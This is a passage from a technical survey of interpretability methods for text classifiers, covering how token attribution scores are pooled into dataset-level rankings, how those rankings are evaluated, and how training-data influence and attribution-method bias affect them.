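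The formula also ignores texts where a phrase occurs but misses the top k. If every flag in the three-word example were a first place, "the" would score 60/65 = 0.92 and beat "refund" at 40/45 = 0.89, despite its 1,940 misses. If "the" always came fifth, it would score 0.18. The formula therefore works when common words tend to rank poorly within the top k.

On Amazon reviews of electronics, the uniform version ranked "easy", "very pleased with" and "no problems" highest for positive reviews, and "poor", "waste" and "terrible" highest for negative ones. Zhao and colleagues say their two formulas worked best among several, but they support this with lists that read well, which is evidence that the rankings are plausible rather than faithful to the model.

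### The probabilistic rule

Mor and colleagues assume that some flags are mistakes. They model each class with two hidden distributions of words, q for words that really act as anchors and p for all other words. A flagged position gets its word from q with probability α. Otherwise the flag is wrong and the word comes from p, as it does at every unflagged position. They choose the p and q that make the observed texts most probable, then rank the words by q.

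The solution is short. Let F⁺(w) be the share of all flagged occurrences that belong to w, and F⁻(w) its share of all unflagged occurrences. Unflagged words come only from p, so the best estimate of p is F⁻. Flagged words come from the mixture αq + (1 − α)p, so the best estimate of the mixture is F⁺. Solving for q gives

q(w) = F⁺(w)/α − (1/α − 1) × F⁻(w)

Mor and colleagues derive the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. The three words in the example have 101 flagged and 1,950 unflagged occurrences between them. With α = 0.5 the formula becomes 2F⁺ − F⁻:

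- "the": 2 × 60/101 − 1,940/1,950 = 0.19
- "refund": 2 × 40/101 − 10/1,950 = 0.79
- "gasket": 2 × 1/101 − 0 = 0.02

"The" pays for making up nearly all of the unflagged words, and "gasket" stays low because one flag is a tiny share of 101.

The order depends on α, which the user has to choose. Setting α to 1 means trusting every flag, so the rule ranks words exactly as the sum does. In this example, "the" ranks first when α is above about 0.80 and last when it is below about 0.41. Mor and colleagues use 0.5 in their experiments.

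The estimate can also be negative, which is impossible for a probability. If the method had flagged "the" 40 times instead of 60, the word's q would be −0.007. Mor and colleagues smooth the values to remove negative numbers while preserving the ranking.

With α = 0.5, a word gets a positive score whenever its share of the flags is more than half its share of the unflagged words. Many common words meet that condition, so the rule reduces the bias towards them without eliminating it. The rule also ranks rare cues low, because a token that decides the prediction in 1% of texts accounts for few of the flags even if the method flags it every time. Anyone looking for rare artifacts should therefore also check an average, limited to tokens that occur a minimum number of times.

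### Comparing two sets of flags

In *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) use the probabilistic rule alongside the log-odds ratio with a Dirichlet prior, a statistic for comparing the vocabularies of two groups. Their classifier decides whether a customer-service message came from a person or a chatbot. They separate the tokens that pushed towards "chatbot" from those that pushed towards "human", then use the statistic to find words that are unusually common in one group.

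Let y₁ and y₂ be a word's counts in the two collections, and let a be a prior count added to both. If the collections are equally large and much larger than these counts, the statistic is approximately

z(w) = log[(y₁ + a)/(y₂ + a)] / √( 1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a) )

The numerator measures how lopsided the word's counts are, and the denominator measures the uncertainty in that estimate. With the counts from the complaints example (60 and 15 for "the", 40 and 0 for "refund", 1 and 0 for "gasket") and a = 1 for every word, the scores are 4.8, 3.7 and 0.6. "The" ranks first because z favors frequent words, as the competency statistic does.

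An informative prior corrects this by giving common words larger prior counts. If each word's prior is a tenth of its occurrences (200, 5 and 0.1), the scores become 2.1 for "the", 4.7 for "refund" and 0.7 for "gasket". These scores give the same order as the probabilistic rule, and that order similarly depends on a number the user chooses.

Yuan and colleagues grouped pieces of messages by dialogue act, meaning what the speaker is doing, such as stating a hotel preference. Their main finding is that one list per dialogue act predicted the effect of deleting words better than one list for the whole dataset, on both of their datasets and with both pooling rules. When customers stated their travel needs, for example, "any recommendations?" pointed to a chatbot and "my wife" to a person. A single list hides such differences, so separate lists are worth making when a dataset has obvious subgroups.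 But each separate list is based on fewer texts, which makes the rare-word problem worse.

### Measuring the quality of a ranking

Researchers usually compare pooling rules by deleting words in the order of the ranking and recording how far the model's probability falls. The result is a perturbation curve, and the usual summary is the area over it (AOPC). Van der Linden and colleagues remove from each text the K words in it that rank highest in the pooled list:

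AOPC_global = 1/(K + 1) × average over texts of Σₖ [f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 0 to K

Here f is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the text without its k highest-ranked words.

Van der Linden and colleagues pooled LIME scores for two classifiers. One judged the sentiment of 3,000 short review sentences, and the other sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. The square-root rule did only slightly better than deleting random words, and its first few deletions had no more effect than random ones. The average did best on sentiment, and the entropy-weighted rule did best on the 20 topics. They suggest that with many classes, low scores in explanations of other classes lower the average. The entropy penalty is also milder with 20 classes, which may have helped the entropy-weighted rule.

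Mor and colleagues change the measure so that it tests only the words that a user would see. They delete only words on the top-k list, and texts that contain none of them stay as they are:

AOPCᵏ(G, c) = 1/(k + 1) × average over texts d in class c of Σᵢ [f(d, c) − f(dⁱ, c)], for i = 1 to k

Here f(d, c) is the probability of class c for text d, and dⁱ is d with every occurrence of the first i listed words removed. Suppose the list is "refund" followed by "awful", and a review containing both words has a probability of 0.90. Removing "refund" lowers the probability to 0.70, and removing both words lowers it to 0.40. The review contributes (0.20 + 0.50)/3 = 0.23, and a review containing neither word contributes zero.

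They tested the rules on tweets about the coronavirus and about the film *The Social Dilemma*, labeled for sentiment, and on Amazon reviews of toys and of home goods, labeled for spam. The datasets ranged from about 7,000 to 33,000 texts, none longer than 200 characters. Their main model was DeBERTa, a variant of BERT, and they got consistent results with BERT and logistic regression. For each class, they pooled the flags from the test set into a list of 20 words.

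The first few words ranked by the probabilistic rule consistently had the largest effect. Over the whole list, the square-root and entropy-weighted rules scored about as well. The average did worse than all of them, although it had been the best rule for sentiment in the earlier study. The change of measure probably explains much of this. When every text loses its own K highest-ranked words, putting rare words at the top of the list barely affects the score, because most texts don't contain them and lose common words from further down instead. But a list of rare words leaves almost every text unchanged if only 20 listed words count. The 20-word test is more relevant to someone who will read only 20 words.

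The lists themselves differed more than the scores. These are the first ten words for toy reviews that the model classified as not spam:

| Rule | First ten words |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic | not, but, disappointment, broke, small, it, would, waste, only, price |
| Square root | not, but, it, the, disappointment, to, this, broke, was, small |
| Average | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains, tone, files, obscure, faint, health |

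The average's list is full of rare words. The other two lists share six of their ten words, which helps explain their similar scores, but the other four words on the square-root list are "the", "to", "this" and "was". For the positive coronavirus tweets, the square-root rule also listed "19", "corona" and "co", the last probably from shortened web links. The probabilistic rule moved "19" down to about 50th place and "corona" and "co" below 700th, which made room for words such as "safety" and "relief".

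Mor and colleagues conclude that the probabilistic lists are more useful and that AOPC fails to capture this. They may well be right for a user who wants a quick idea of what the model learned. But they based this on reading the lists, which again tests plausibility, and the model could have relied on "co". They also tested listed words by adding sentences containing them to other texts, but only for the probabilistic rule.

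### Stop-word and rarity filters

Filtering out words is a cruder way to address both errors. Mor and colleagues remove stop words, which they consider uninformative, and words that occur fewer than five times. Both filters also save time, and the researchers report a negligible loss of quality.

In the example, the stop-word filter removes "the" and the rarity filter removes "gasket". Every rule in the first table then ranks "refund" first, so the filters influence the final list as much as the formula does. In the toy reviews, the stop-word filter removed "not" and "but", the two highest-ranked words on the probabilistic list. Such a filter can also delete evidence of an artifact.

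The rarity filter is easier to defend, because a token that occurs four times in 10,000 texts cannot affect many predictions. Its weakness is the sharp cut-off, since a word flagged in all 5 of its occurrences passes and still ranks above "refund" on the average.

A standard alternative is to rank words by the lower end of a confidence interval for their flag rate. The 95% Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, gives 0.67 for 40 of 50, 0.57 for 5 of 5, 0.21 for 1 of 1 and 0.02 for 60 of 2,000. "Refund" then ranks first without any cut-off, and a rare but reliable cue can still rank high.

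### Computing cost

Pooling takes little compute, but producing the scores may take a lot. A gradient method needs roughly one forward and one backward pass through the model per text. LIME with 1,000 altered copies per text needs 25 million predictions for the 25,000 reviews in IMDB's test set. Anchors can be slower still, since it tests every token separately. When Mor and colleagues ran the published code on 10,000 documents, it took almost two days, which better code cut to a little over an hour.

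They then made it faster by exploiting the fact that a user only wants the top of the list:

- The program keeps a provisional top 20 and updates it after each document, so the user can stop at any time. It starts with the texts that the model classified most confidently.
- It skips words that can no longer reach the top. If a word has 3 flags and 10 occurrences left, its sum cannot exceed 13, and the program can ignore it if the 20th word already has 15. This saves 30–40% of the running time.
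- The language model chooses each replacement word from 50 candidates instead of 500. This consistently improved the lists as well as saving time.
- The program accepts less statistical certainty for each flag. A single explanation needs that certainty, but a pooled list averages out many of the errors.
- The threshold τ drops for words that have already earned many flags, so the program needs fewer samples to flag them again.

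Lowering the threshold reduced quality the most. It makes the process partly circular, because a word flagged early is then easier to flag again. Together, the changes make the computation up to 30 times faster, usually with a small loss in AOPC, and the faster lists share about 80% of their words with the originals. A user who needs an exact order should not lower the threshold. For a first look at a model, the fast version seems good enough, and so does running the method on a random sample of the texts.

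### Selecting a few explanations instead

Pooling discards the context in which a word mattered. An alternative is to keep whole explanations and choose a small set that represents the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed the first version, submodular pick, in the paper that introduced LIME. The user sets a budget of B texts, and the program looks for the set V that covers as much importance as possible:

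coverage(V) = sum of G_sq(w) over all words w that appear in at least one explanation in V

A second explanation built on the same words adds nothing to the coverage, so the program favors explanations that add new words. The square root does affect the result here. Suppose one explanation contains a word with a summed score of 100, and another contains two words with 36 each. The first ranks higher if the program adds the plain sums, 100 against 72, but the second ranks higher if it adds their square roots, 12 against 10.

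Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the program repeatedly adds whichever text increases the coverage most. This greedy method always reaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users who had to choose between two classifiers. Both had nearly the same validation accuracy, but one relied more on planted features that stopped predicting the label in the test data. The simulated users chose correctly more often when submodular pick selected the texts than when the texts were random, especially if they saw only a few. But these users recognized every planted feature they saw, and a person would probably struggle to do that with tokens such as "8" or "/".

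Later methods choose explanations by how well they predict the model's output. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2020) treats each explanation as a small model that is valid within some distance of the data point it explains. It uses integer programming, an exact optimization technique, to choose at most K explanations that together cover as many points as possible, where each must agree with the classifier at a minimum rate. On medical data with several classes, the chosen sets agreed with the classifier 90% of the time but covered only 40–50% of the points, while existing global methods covered all the points and agreed 70% of the time.

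Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, drop the notion of distance. An explanation gᵢ covers a data point xⱼ if its prediction is close enough to the model's output ŷⱼ, wherever the point lies:

C(S, ε) = (number of points j for which some i in S has loss(gᵢ(xⱼ), ŷⱼ) ≤ ε) / n

They choose the set S greedily, with the same 63% guarantee, and their preferred version balances coverage against average error. On several of their twelve datasets, as few as five explanations matched the model about as well as the full set of 500. Greedy selection took seconds, while integer programming took hundreds or thousands.

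One result is a reason for caution about local explanations in general. On a dataset of census records, a single linear model for all the data predicted the classifier's outputs on new points better than the full set of local explanations did, although the linear model was accurate enough on only about 60% of the points.

All twelve datasets are tables, and the closest to text is a spam dataset that reduces each message to 57 numbers. The method also needs explanations that can make predictions for other inputs. Grad-L2 scores cannot do that, and a LIME explanation of one review has no weights for words that the review lacks. Submodular pick is therefore the more practical choice for a text classifier. It also works well with a pooled ranking, which suggests suspicious tokens that the selected texts then show in context.

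Recent theoretical work skips local scores and searches for a small set of features that largely determines the model's output over the whole input space. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that this can be easier than explaining one prediction. Adding a feature to a global set never makes the set worse, so a greedy algorithm can quickly find a set with no superfluous members. The greedy approach fails when explaining a single prediction because an extra feature can make the set worse. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) cites a related guarantee that a greedy algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best global set under certain assumptions. One assumption is that the features vary independently, which isn't true of words in a sentence.

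## Ranking tokens from the training examples that influenced a prediction

The rankings so far contain only tokens from the texts being explained, so they omit any cue that is missing from those texts, even if the model depends on it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, created such a case with images. They added a red square to the corner of the training images of sheep, then trained a classifier to tell sheep from cows. The classifier came to rely on the square and often labelled sheep without one as cows. When they applied a standard attribution method to one of these errors, it highlighted the sheep, since the test image had no square. Scoring the pixels of the training image that most influenced the error picked out the square.

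The same could happen with text. If nearly all positive training reviews ended in a star rating, a classifier might label a warm review negative because it lacked a rating, and no token in that review would explain why. Training-feature attribution instead scores the tokens in training examples. It depends on instance attribution, which finds the training examples that influenced a prediction.

### Influence functions

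The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to delete it, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. Doing this for 10,000 examples takes 10,000 retrainings. Influence functions estimate the change from the trained model alone.

Suppose the weight of training example zᵢ in the training loss rises by a tiny amount ε. The model's parameters θ then shift by

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

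Here ∇L(zᵢ) is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the parameters, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around its minimum. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the test text's loss gives the change in that loss. Reversing the sign gives the influence score:

I(z_t, zᵢ) = ∇L(z_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) applied this to BERT in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. They computed the test loss for the label the model predicted, so a positive score means the training example supported the prediction and a negative score means it opposed it.

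The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. For BERT, storing it would take about 12 petabytes, according to *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021). Approximations avoid storing it but were still slow on the hardware used in the paper. With only BERT's top five layers, processing one test text took about five minutes, so the 1,821 test texts of SST2 would have taken six days.

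### Relative influence and similarity

Using only the last layer cuts the time to under a hundredth of a second per text. Dropping the Hessian simplifies the calculation further, to the dot product of two gradients. However, dot products favour training examples with large gradients. Take a model with two parameters, a test gradient of (1, 2), and training examples A and B with gradients of (2, 1) and (10, 0). The dot products are 4 for A and 10 for B, so B ranks first, although A's gradient points in a more similar direction. The cosines of the angles are 0.80 and 0.45, which puts A first. Relative influence makes this correction and keeps the Hessian:

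RIF(z_t, zᵢ) = cos( H^(−1/2) ∇L(z_t), H^(−1/2) ∇L(zᵢ) )

Similarity methods take the network's last internal representation f of each text and rank training texts by their closeness to the test text, for example by −‖f_t − fᵢ‖². They use neither gradients nor training labels, and a similar text may not have influenced the prediction.

Ranking training texts by similarity works surprisingly well. For each of 50 test texts, Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed the 500 highest-ranked training texts and retrained BERT. On SST2, the probability of the original prediction fell by 0.54 with either similarity or relative influence, compared with 0.02 for random removals. On MNLI, an inference dataset that covers several genres, it fell by 0.27 with similarity and 0.35 with relative influence. But similarity rankings correlated only modestly with gradient-based ones, so the two kinds of method can attribute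 the same prediction to quite different sets of training texts.

Without normalization, training examples with a high loss tended to dominate the rankings for many test texts, so a pooled list would mostly describe those few examples. A few examples can also dominate for reasons other than a poor estimate. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) measured influence by training a model further, and found that for almost all the SST2 test texts examined, the same two training texts were the most influential in the subset tested.

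### Why influential examples are hard to read

A list of influential examples still leaves the reader to guess what made them influential. Han and colleagues illustrate this with HANS, a test set for natural language inference in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Their model correctly predicted that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training example that most supported this prediction had "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis. Another example paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price".

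The two sentences in each pair share most of their words, but the pairs have nothing to do with managers or secretaries. A reader who didn't already suspect word overlap could easily miss what the pairs have in common.

Han and colleagues checked their suspicion by plotting each training example's influence against its word overlap and fitting a quadratic curve. The curve should bend upwards if the examples that most strongly support a prediction and those that most strongly oppose it both have high overlap. It did, and the average bend was about five times as large for HANS texts as for ordinary MNLI texts. This test only works for an artifact someone has already thought of. Han and colleagues also warn that finding an artifact in the most influential examples is "necessary but not sufficient" for concluding that the model used it.

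### Training-feature attribution step by step

*Pair the Dots* was an early attempt to narrow the search. *Pair the Dots* (2020) starts from a high-scoring token in the test text and estimates which parts of which training examples made the model attend to it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues developed a more general procedure that produces a ranked list:

1. Take a test text and compute the influence of every training example on its prediction.
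2. Keep the top and bottom k% of the training examples.
3. In each of these, compute the gradient of the influence score with respect to each token's embedding, and average the gradient's values into one score per token. Integrated Gradients can replace the plain gradient.
4. Record the highest-scoring token of each example.
5. Sort the recorded tokens by how often they appear.

The gradient in step 3 measures how quickly the example's influence would change if the token's embedding changed slightly. Repeating the procedure over a validation set and combining the lists gives a dataset-level ranking.

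Suppose a classifier has labelled "A pleasant surprise. 8/10" as positive, and steps 2 to 4 produce this (the numbers are invented):

| Training review | Label | Influence | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loved it. 8/10 | positive | 2.1 | 8 |
| A gem. 8/10 | positive | 1.9 | 8 |
| Great fun for kids | positive | 1.4 | great |
| Slow and dull | negative | −1.3 | dull |
| How did this get 8/10? | negative | −1.6 | 8 |

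The token "8" ranks first, with a count of three. The last review opposes the prediction because it resembles the test review but has the other label. Keeping the bottom k% makes sense because a cue can also matter in opposing examples like this one.

Step 5 is the rank count from the previous section with a cut-off of one token per text, so it has the same weaknesses.

The alternative is to skip the token gradients and fit a logistic regression to separate the most influential training examples from the least influential ones. The regression represents each text as a bag of words, which records the words but not their order, and gives each word a weight. The words with the largest weights are the most associated with high influence. A word like "the", which is common in both groups, should get little weight. In a set of yes-or-no reading questions, "same" had one of the ten largest weights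 for half of the test questions that contained it.

### Star ratings in IMDB

To test these methods, Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews and used the 100 test reviews with star ratings described in the introduction. Deleting the ratings flipped 9% of predictions, and reversing them flipped 34%. Changing the rating to 1 in every positive review and 10 in every negative review flipped 38%.

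Each method then produced five tokens per test review, and a number from 1 to 10 among the five counted as a hit. Input attribution took the five highest-scoring tokens of the test review. Training-feature attribution used k = 10, so it recorded one token from each of 1,000 training reviews (500 from each end of the ranking) and kept the five most frequent. The table gives the percentage of test reviews with a hit:

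| How tokens are scored | Test review | Training reviews, by relative influence | Training reviews, by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 64 | 98 | 84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 78 | 78 | 53 |
| Bag-of-words classifier | – | 48 | 99 |
| All tokens equal | – | 0 | – |

Random tokens scored 1.7%. The last row is zero because the most frequent tokens in the influential reviews are never ratings, so finding those reviews is not enough without token scores.

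The best combinations clearly beat input attribution, but they would have been hard to predict. The bag-of-words classifier produced both the best result and the worst. The invented reviews above suggest a possible reason. With relative influence, the bottom of the ranking contains reviews that resemble the test review but have the opposite label, and these may also contain ratings. A classifier that contrasts top with bottom would then give ratings little weight. With similarity, the bottom contains the least similar reviews, so ratings could stand out.

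The comparison also favours training-feature attribution in two ways. Each of its lists combines evidence from 1,000 reviews, which averages out noise, while input attribution had to find the rating in a single review. It would be fairer to pool input attribution's rankings over all 100 test reviews. The gradient scores also average the gradient's values, a method that did far worse than Grad-L2 on BERT in the planted-cue experiments, so input attribution with Grad-L2 might do much better than 64%.

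A hit rate of 99% also does not measure faithfulness. Even the harshest edit left 62% of the predictions unchanged, so many of them may have depended on the prose alone. A faithful method could leave the rating out of its top five for some of those reviews.

The purely statistical methods did poorly. One of the top five tokens by PMI was a number, and none of the top five by competency score was, although ratings appeared in that method's top ten. Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, since those methods did not use the test reviews full of ratings.

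### Word overlap in HANS

Input attribution on HANS examples cannot easily show that a model relies on word overlap, because every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Any hypothesis word that a method highlights is therefore a shared word. MNLI's training pairs are more varied, so if a method consistently highlights the shared words in those pairs, that is evidence that the model relies on overlap.

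Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs, sampled 1,000 HANS pairs and looked at those that the model wrongly classified as entailment. They measured how often the top token in an influential training pair appeared in both of its sentences:

| How tokens are scored | By relative influence | By similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 37.9% | 71.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.5% | 80.9% |
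| All tokens equal | 32.0% | – |

The random baseline was 16.7%. With relative influence, most of the improvement came from choosing the training pairs, and scoring their tokens added only six to eight percentage points.

Similarity did far better, and the difference seems to lie in the token scores. Similarity probably didn't find pairs with more overlap, since in the earlier comparison by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, the top pair had an average overlap rate of 0.56 with similarity and 0.55 with relative influence, against 0.40 for random pairs. Relative influence with plain gradients did well on IMDB but is a poor choice here.

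Even an 81% rate would not make the artifact visible in a ranked list, because the shared words differ from pair to pair. Someone has to look at the highlighted pairs and notice what the highlighted words have in common.

### How reliable the evidence is

Both experiments used test texts chosen because they contained the artifact. An ordinary sample of 100 IMDB reviews would include only about a dozen with ratings. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest caveat to their approach is that it needs a good validation set. Their search for unknown artifacts in hate-speech data used an ordinary split, which is closer to normal practice, and found punctuation marks. In their small user study with simulated artifacts, training-feature attribution helped people more than input attribution or a list of influential examples did.

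The influence estimates can also be inaccurate. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found them fairly accurate in small, shallow image classifiers but often wrong in deep and wide ones. Their accuracy also depended on the training settings and the test example. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues still considered the cause unclear.

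The influence formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. It also considers one example at a time. If 600 training reviews contain ratings, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, although deleting all 600 might change a lot. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets influence as the model's response to giving an example more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of what would happen if the example were removed.

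Influence estimates look more reliable for large groups of examples. Han and colleagues removed the 10% of training examples with the highest positive influence and retrained BERT five times from different starting points. The model's confidence in the original predictions fell by 6.0% on sentiment and 11.6% on inference. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% on sentiment and hardly changed it on inference. A pooled list also draws on many examples, so random errors in individual scores should matter less, but pooling cannot remove a systematic bias.

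In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influential examples contain what the model learned from them. They trained pairs of GPT-2-style models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences that showed a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. They examined test items that only the model trained on the full corpus got right. For their largest grammar model, the share of the ten most influential sentences that had the property reached 86% for one construction but only 30% for another. For facts, it was at most 35%.

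Most of the remaining sentences in the grammar tests were indirectly relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Tokens from influential examples may therefore point to something related to the cue rather than the cue itself.

For facts learned from Wikipedia, 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to normalization, which stops large gradients from dominating but gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. Normalization can therefore fill a list with tokens from short texts.

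### Token scores in larger language models

Researchers have since computed token-level influence for language models with billions of parameters, but much of this work scores tokens as targets, measuring how much the model learned from predicting each one. A classifier predicts only the label of a training text, so the text's tokens can matter only as inputs. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so a token can matter as an input or as a target. In a training sentence that ends "the capital of France is Paris", "Paris" could score high as a target, while "France" could score high as an input because it helps the model predict "Paris".

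Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents taught each one. They found that only a few tokens in a document carry the relevant influence, and that averaging over the whole document buries them. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, makes this worse. If the model predicts a token with probability p, the gradients of the two losses they compared are related by

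∇L_cross-entropy = (1 − p) × ∇L_log-odds

where L_log-odds = −log[p/(1 − p)]. At p = 0.99, cross-entropy shrinks a token's gradient to a hundredth of its log-odds value, even if that token states the very fact in question.

In one test with 50 documents per fact, dot products of gradients placed only 1% of the right documents in the top 50. Using the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document raised this to 30%, switching the loss to log-odds raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. The choice of loss also changed which tokens came first. In documents that taught rules for sorting objects, cross-entropy favoured the objects' names, while log-odds favoured the outcomes that answered the question. Pooling top tokens from the same documents could therefore produce very different lists depending on the loss.

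For a text classifier, the loss is computed on one label, so the factor (1 − p) shrinks a training text's whole gradient equally. Relative influence cancels this factor by dividing by the gradient's length. The problem Yu and colleagues found therefore mainly affects language models, where p varies from token to token.

In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) sample many slightly altered versions of the trained model instead of using the Hessian, and record the loss on every token. Two tokens count as related if their losses rise and fall together. In Pythia-2.8B, this method linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three".

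*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) pools these scores over classes of tokens, such as word parts and opening delimiters. Early in training, learning to predict one kind of delimiter helped with the other kind, but the relationship soon reversed. A ranking from a finished model can therefore miss influences that mattered earlier.

Some methods restrict which tokens can appear in the ranking. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) splits influence into contributions from words shared by the training and test texts, so it could not find a cue that the test text lacks. It uses the embedding layer, but *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) responds that middle layers often give more reliable results.

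The token ranking also depends on how the documents are chosen. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) ranked 100,000 training documents for each of 100 prompts to OLMo2-1B, once with an influence method and once with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. The two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents on average, far above the 0.1% expected by chance but low enough to produce quite different token lists. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

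Yu and colleagues caution that a token's score is not the effect of deleting the token, because the model's internal state at each position also reflects the preceding text. Training on edited examples can measure that effect directly. Bacha and George did this with 1,000 pairs of training and test images. For each pair, they kept only some of the training image's pixels and trained the model on it for one more step. Keeping the highest-scoring 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.08 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.08. The same test would work for text by masking all but the highest-scoring tokens in an influential training example, and it doesn't require retraining from scratch.

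## Checking how much of the ranking comes from the attribution method

A full stop may appear near the top of a pooled ranking because of the classifier or because of the attribution method, and pooling more texts will not show which. Suppose each score is the sum of the token's real contribution, the method's bias towards that token, and random noise. Averaging over n occurrences divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n but doesn't change the bias. Suppose also that the full stop's real contribution is zero, the bias is 0.02, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The bias is then too small to see in a single text. Over 10,000 occurrences, the noise in the average falls to 0.002, so the full stop scores ten standard errors above zero despite contributing nothing.

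Training also adds errors that extra texts don't remove. It starts from random values, set by a number called the seed. All the scores come from one trained model, so they share the random effects of that run. Averaging out those effects requires more training runs with different seeds.

### A task with nothing to learn

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok measured bias by giving classifiers a task that has no solution. They generated sequences of 20 tokens and randomly assigned one of two labels to each. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and the third shuffled a set of different punctuation marks. Each dataset had 8,000 training sequences and 1,000 test sequences. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT on every dataset with ten different seeds, and the models did no better than chance, as expected. Then they ran six attribution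 methods and recorded the highest-scoring token in each test sequence.

No position and no type of token says anything about the label, so the counts should be flat. To measure how far they were from flat, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For scale, a method that picked the first of 20 tokens in 60% of sequences and spread its other picks evenly would be 0.53 away from flat. They built three measures on this distance:

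- Bias-agg is the distance between a method's counts, pooled over the ten seeds, and a flat distribution.
- Bias-cons is the average distance between the counts from two seeds, over all 45 pairs of seeds.
- Bias-attr is the average distance between one method's pooled counts and those of each other method.

The table gives Bias-agg for positions in the sequences of full stops and commas, and for token types in the shuffled punctuation marks:

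| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

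Plain gradients did worst in all four columns. On ModernBERT, their position bias came mainly from picking the start of the sequence. Position bias can distort a pooled ranking even though the ranking contains no positions, because many tokens usually appear in the same part of a text. A bias towards the start moves words like "I" and "This" up the ranking, and a bias towards the end does the same for final full stops and probably star ratings.

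ModernBERT, the newer model, had less position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons but more bias towards particular tokens in 15 of 18. Token bias matters more for a list of tokens. Bias-cons averaged between 0.19 and 0.26, so the favoured positions and tokens also shifted from seed to seed. Simulated random picks produced much smaller differences.

On the same ModernBERT models, position bias was 0.66 with plain gradients and 0.07 with LIME, so the choice of attribution method strongly affects the result. Some of the measured bias could still come from the models, because even a classifier trained on random labels may have an output that varies a little more with the first token than with the tenth.

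Kamp and colleagues also found that the method most unlike the others was the one furthest from flat in all six cases for position and four of six for token type. They cautiously suggest that an outlier among methods is more likely to be wrong. The pattern is partly arithmetic, since a method far from flat must also be far from any methods that are nearly flat. Looking for outliers would also not help if most of the methods shared a bias.

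### Why deletion tests missed it

Two standard tests of faithfulness delete tokens and measure the change in the model's output. Let f(x) be the probability of a label for text x, r the text reduced to its highest-scoring tokens, and x∖r the text without them. Then, averaged over texts:

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖r)

If the scores are faithful, the top tokens alone should nearly reproduce the prediction, so sufficiency should be close to zero. Deleting those tokens should lower the predicted probability a lot, so comprehensiveness should be high. Suppose a model gives a review a 0.92 probability of being positive, which falls to 0.80 when only "8" remains and to 0.70 when only "8" is deleted. Sufficiency is then 0.12 and comprehensiveness is 0.22.

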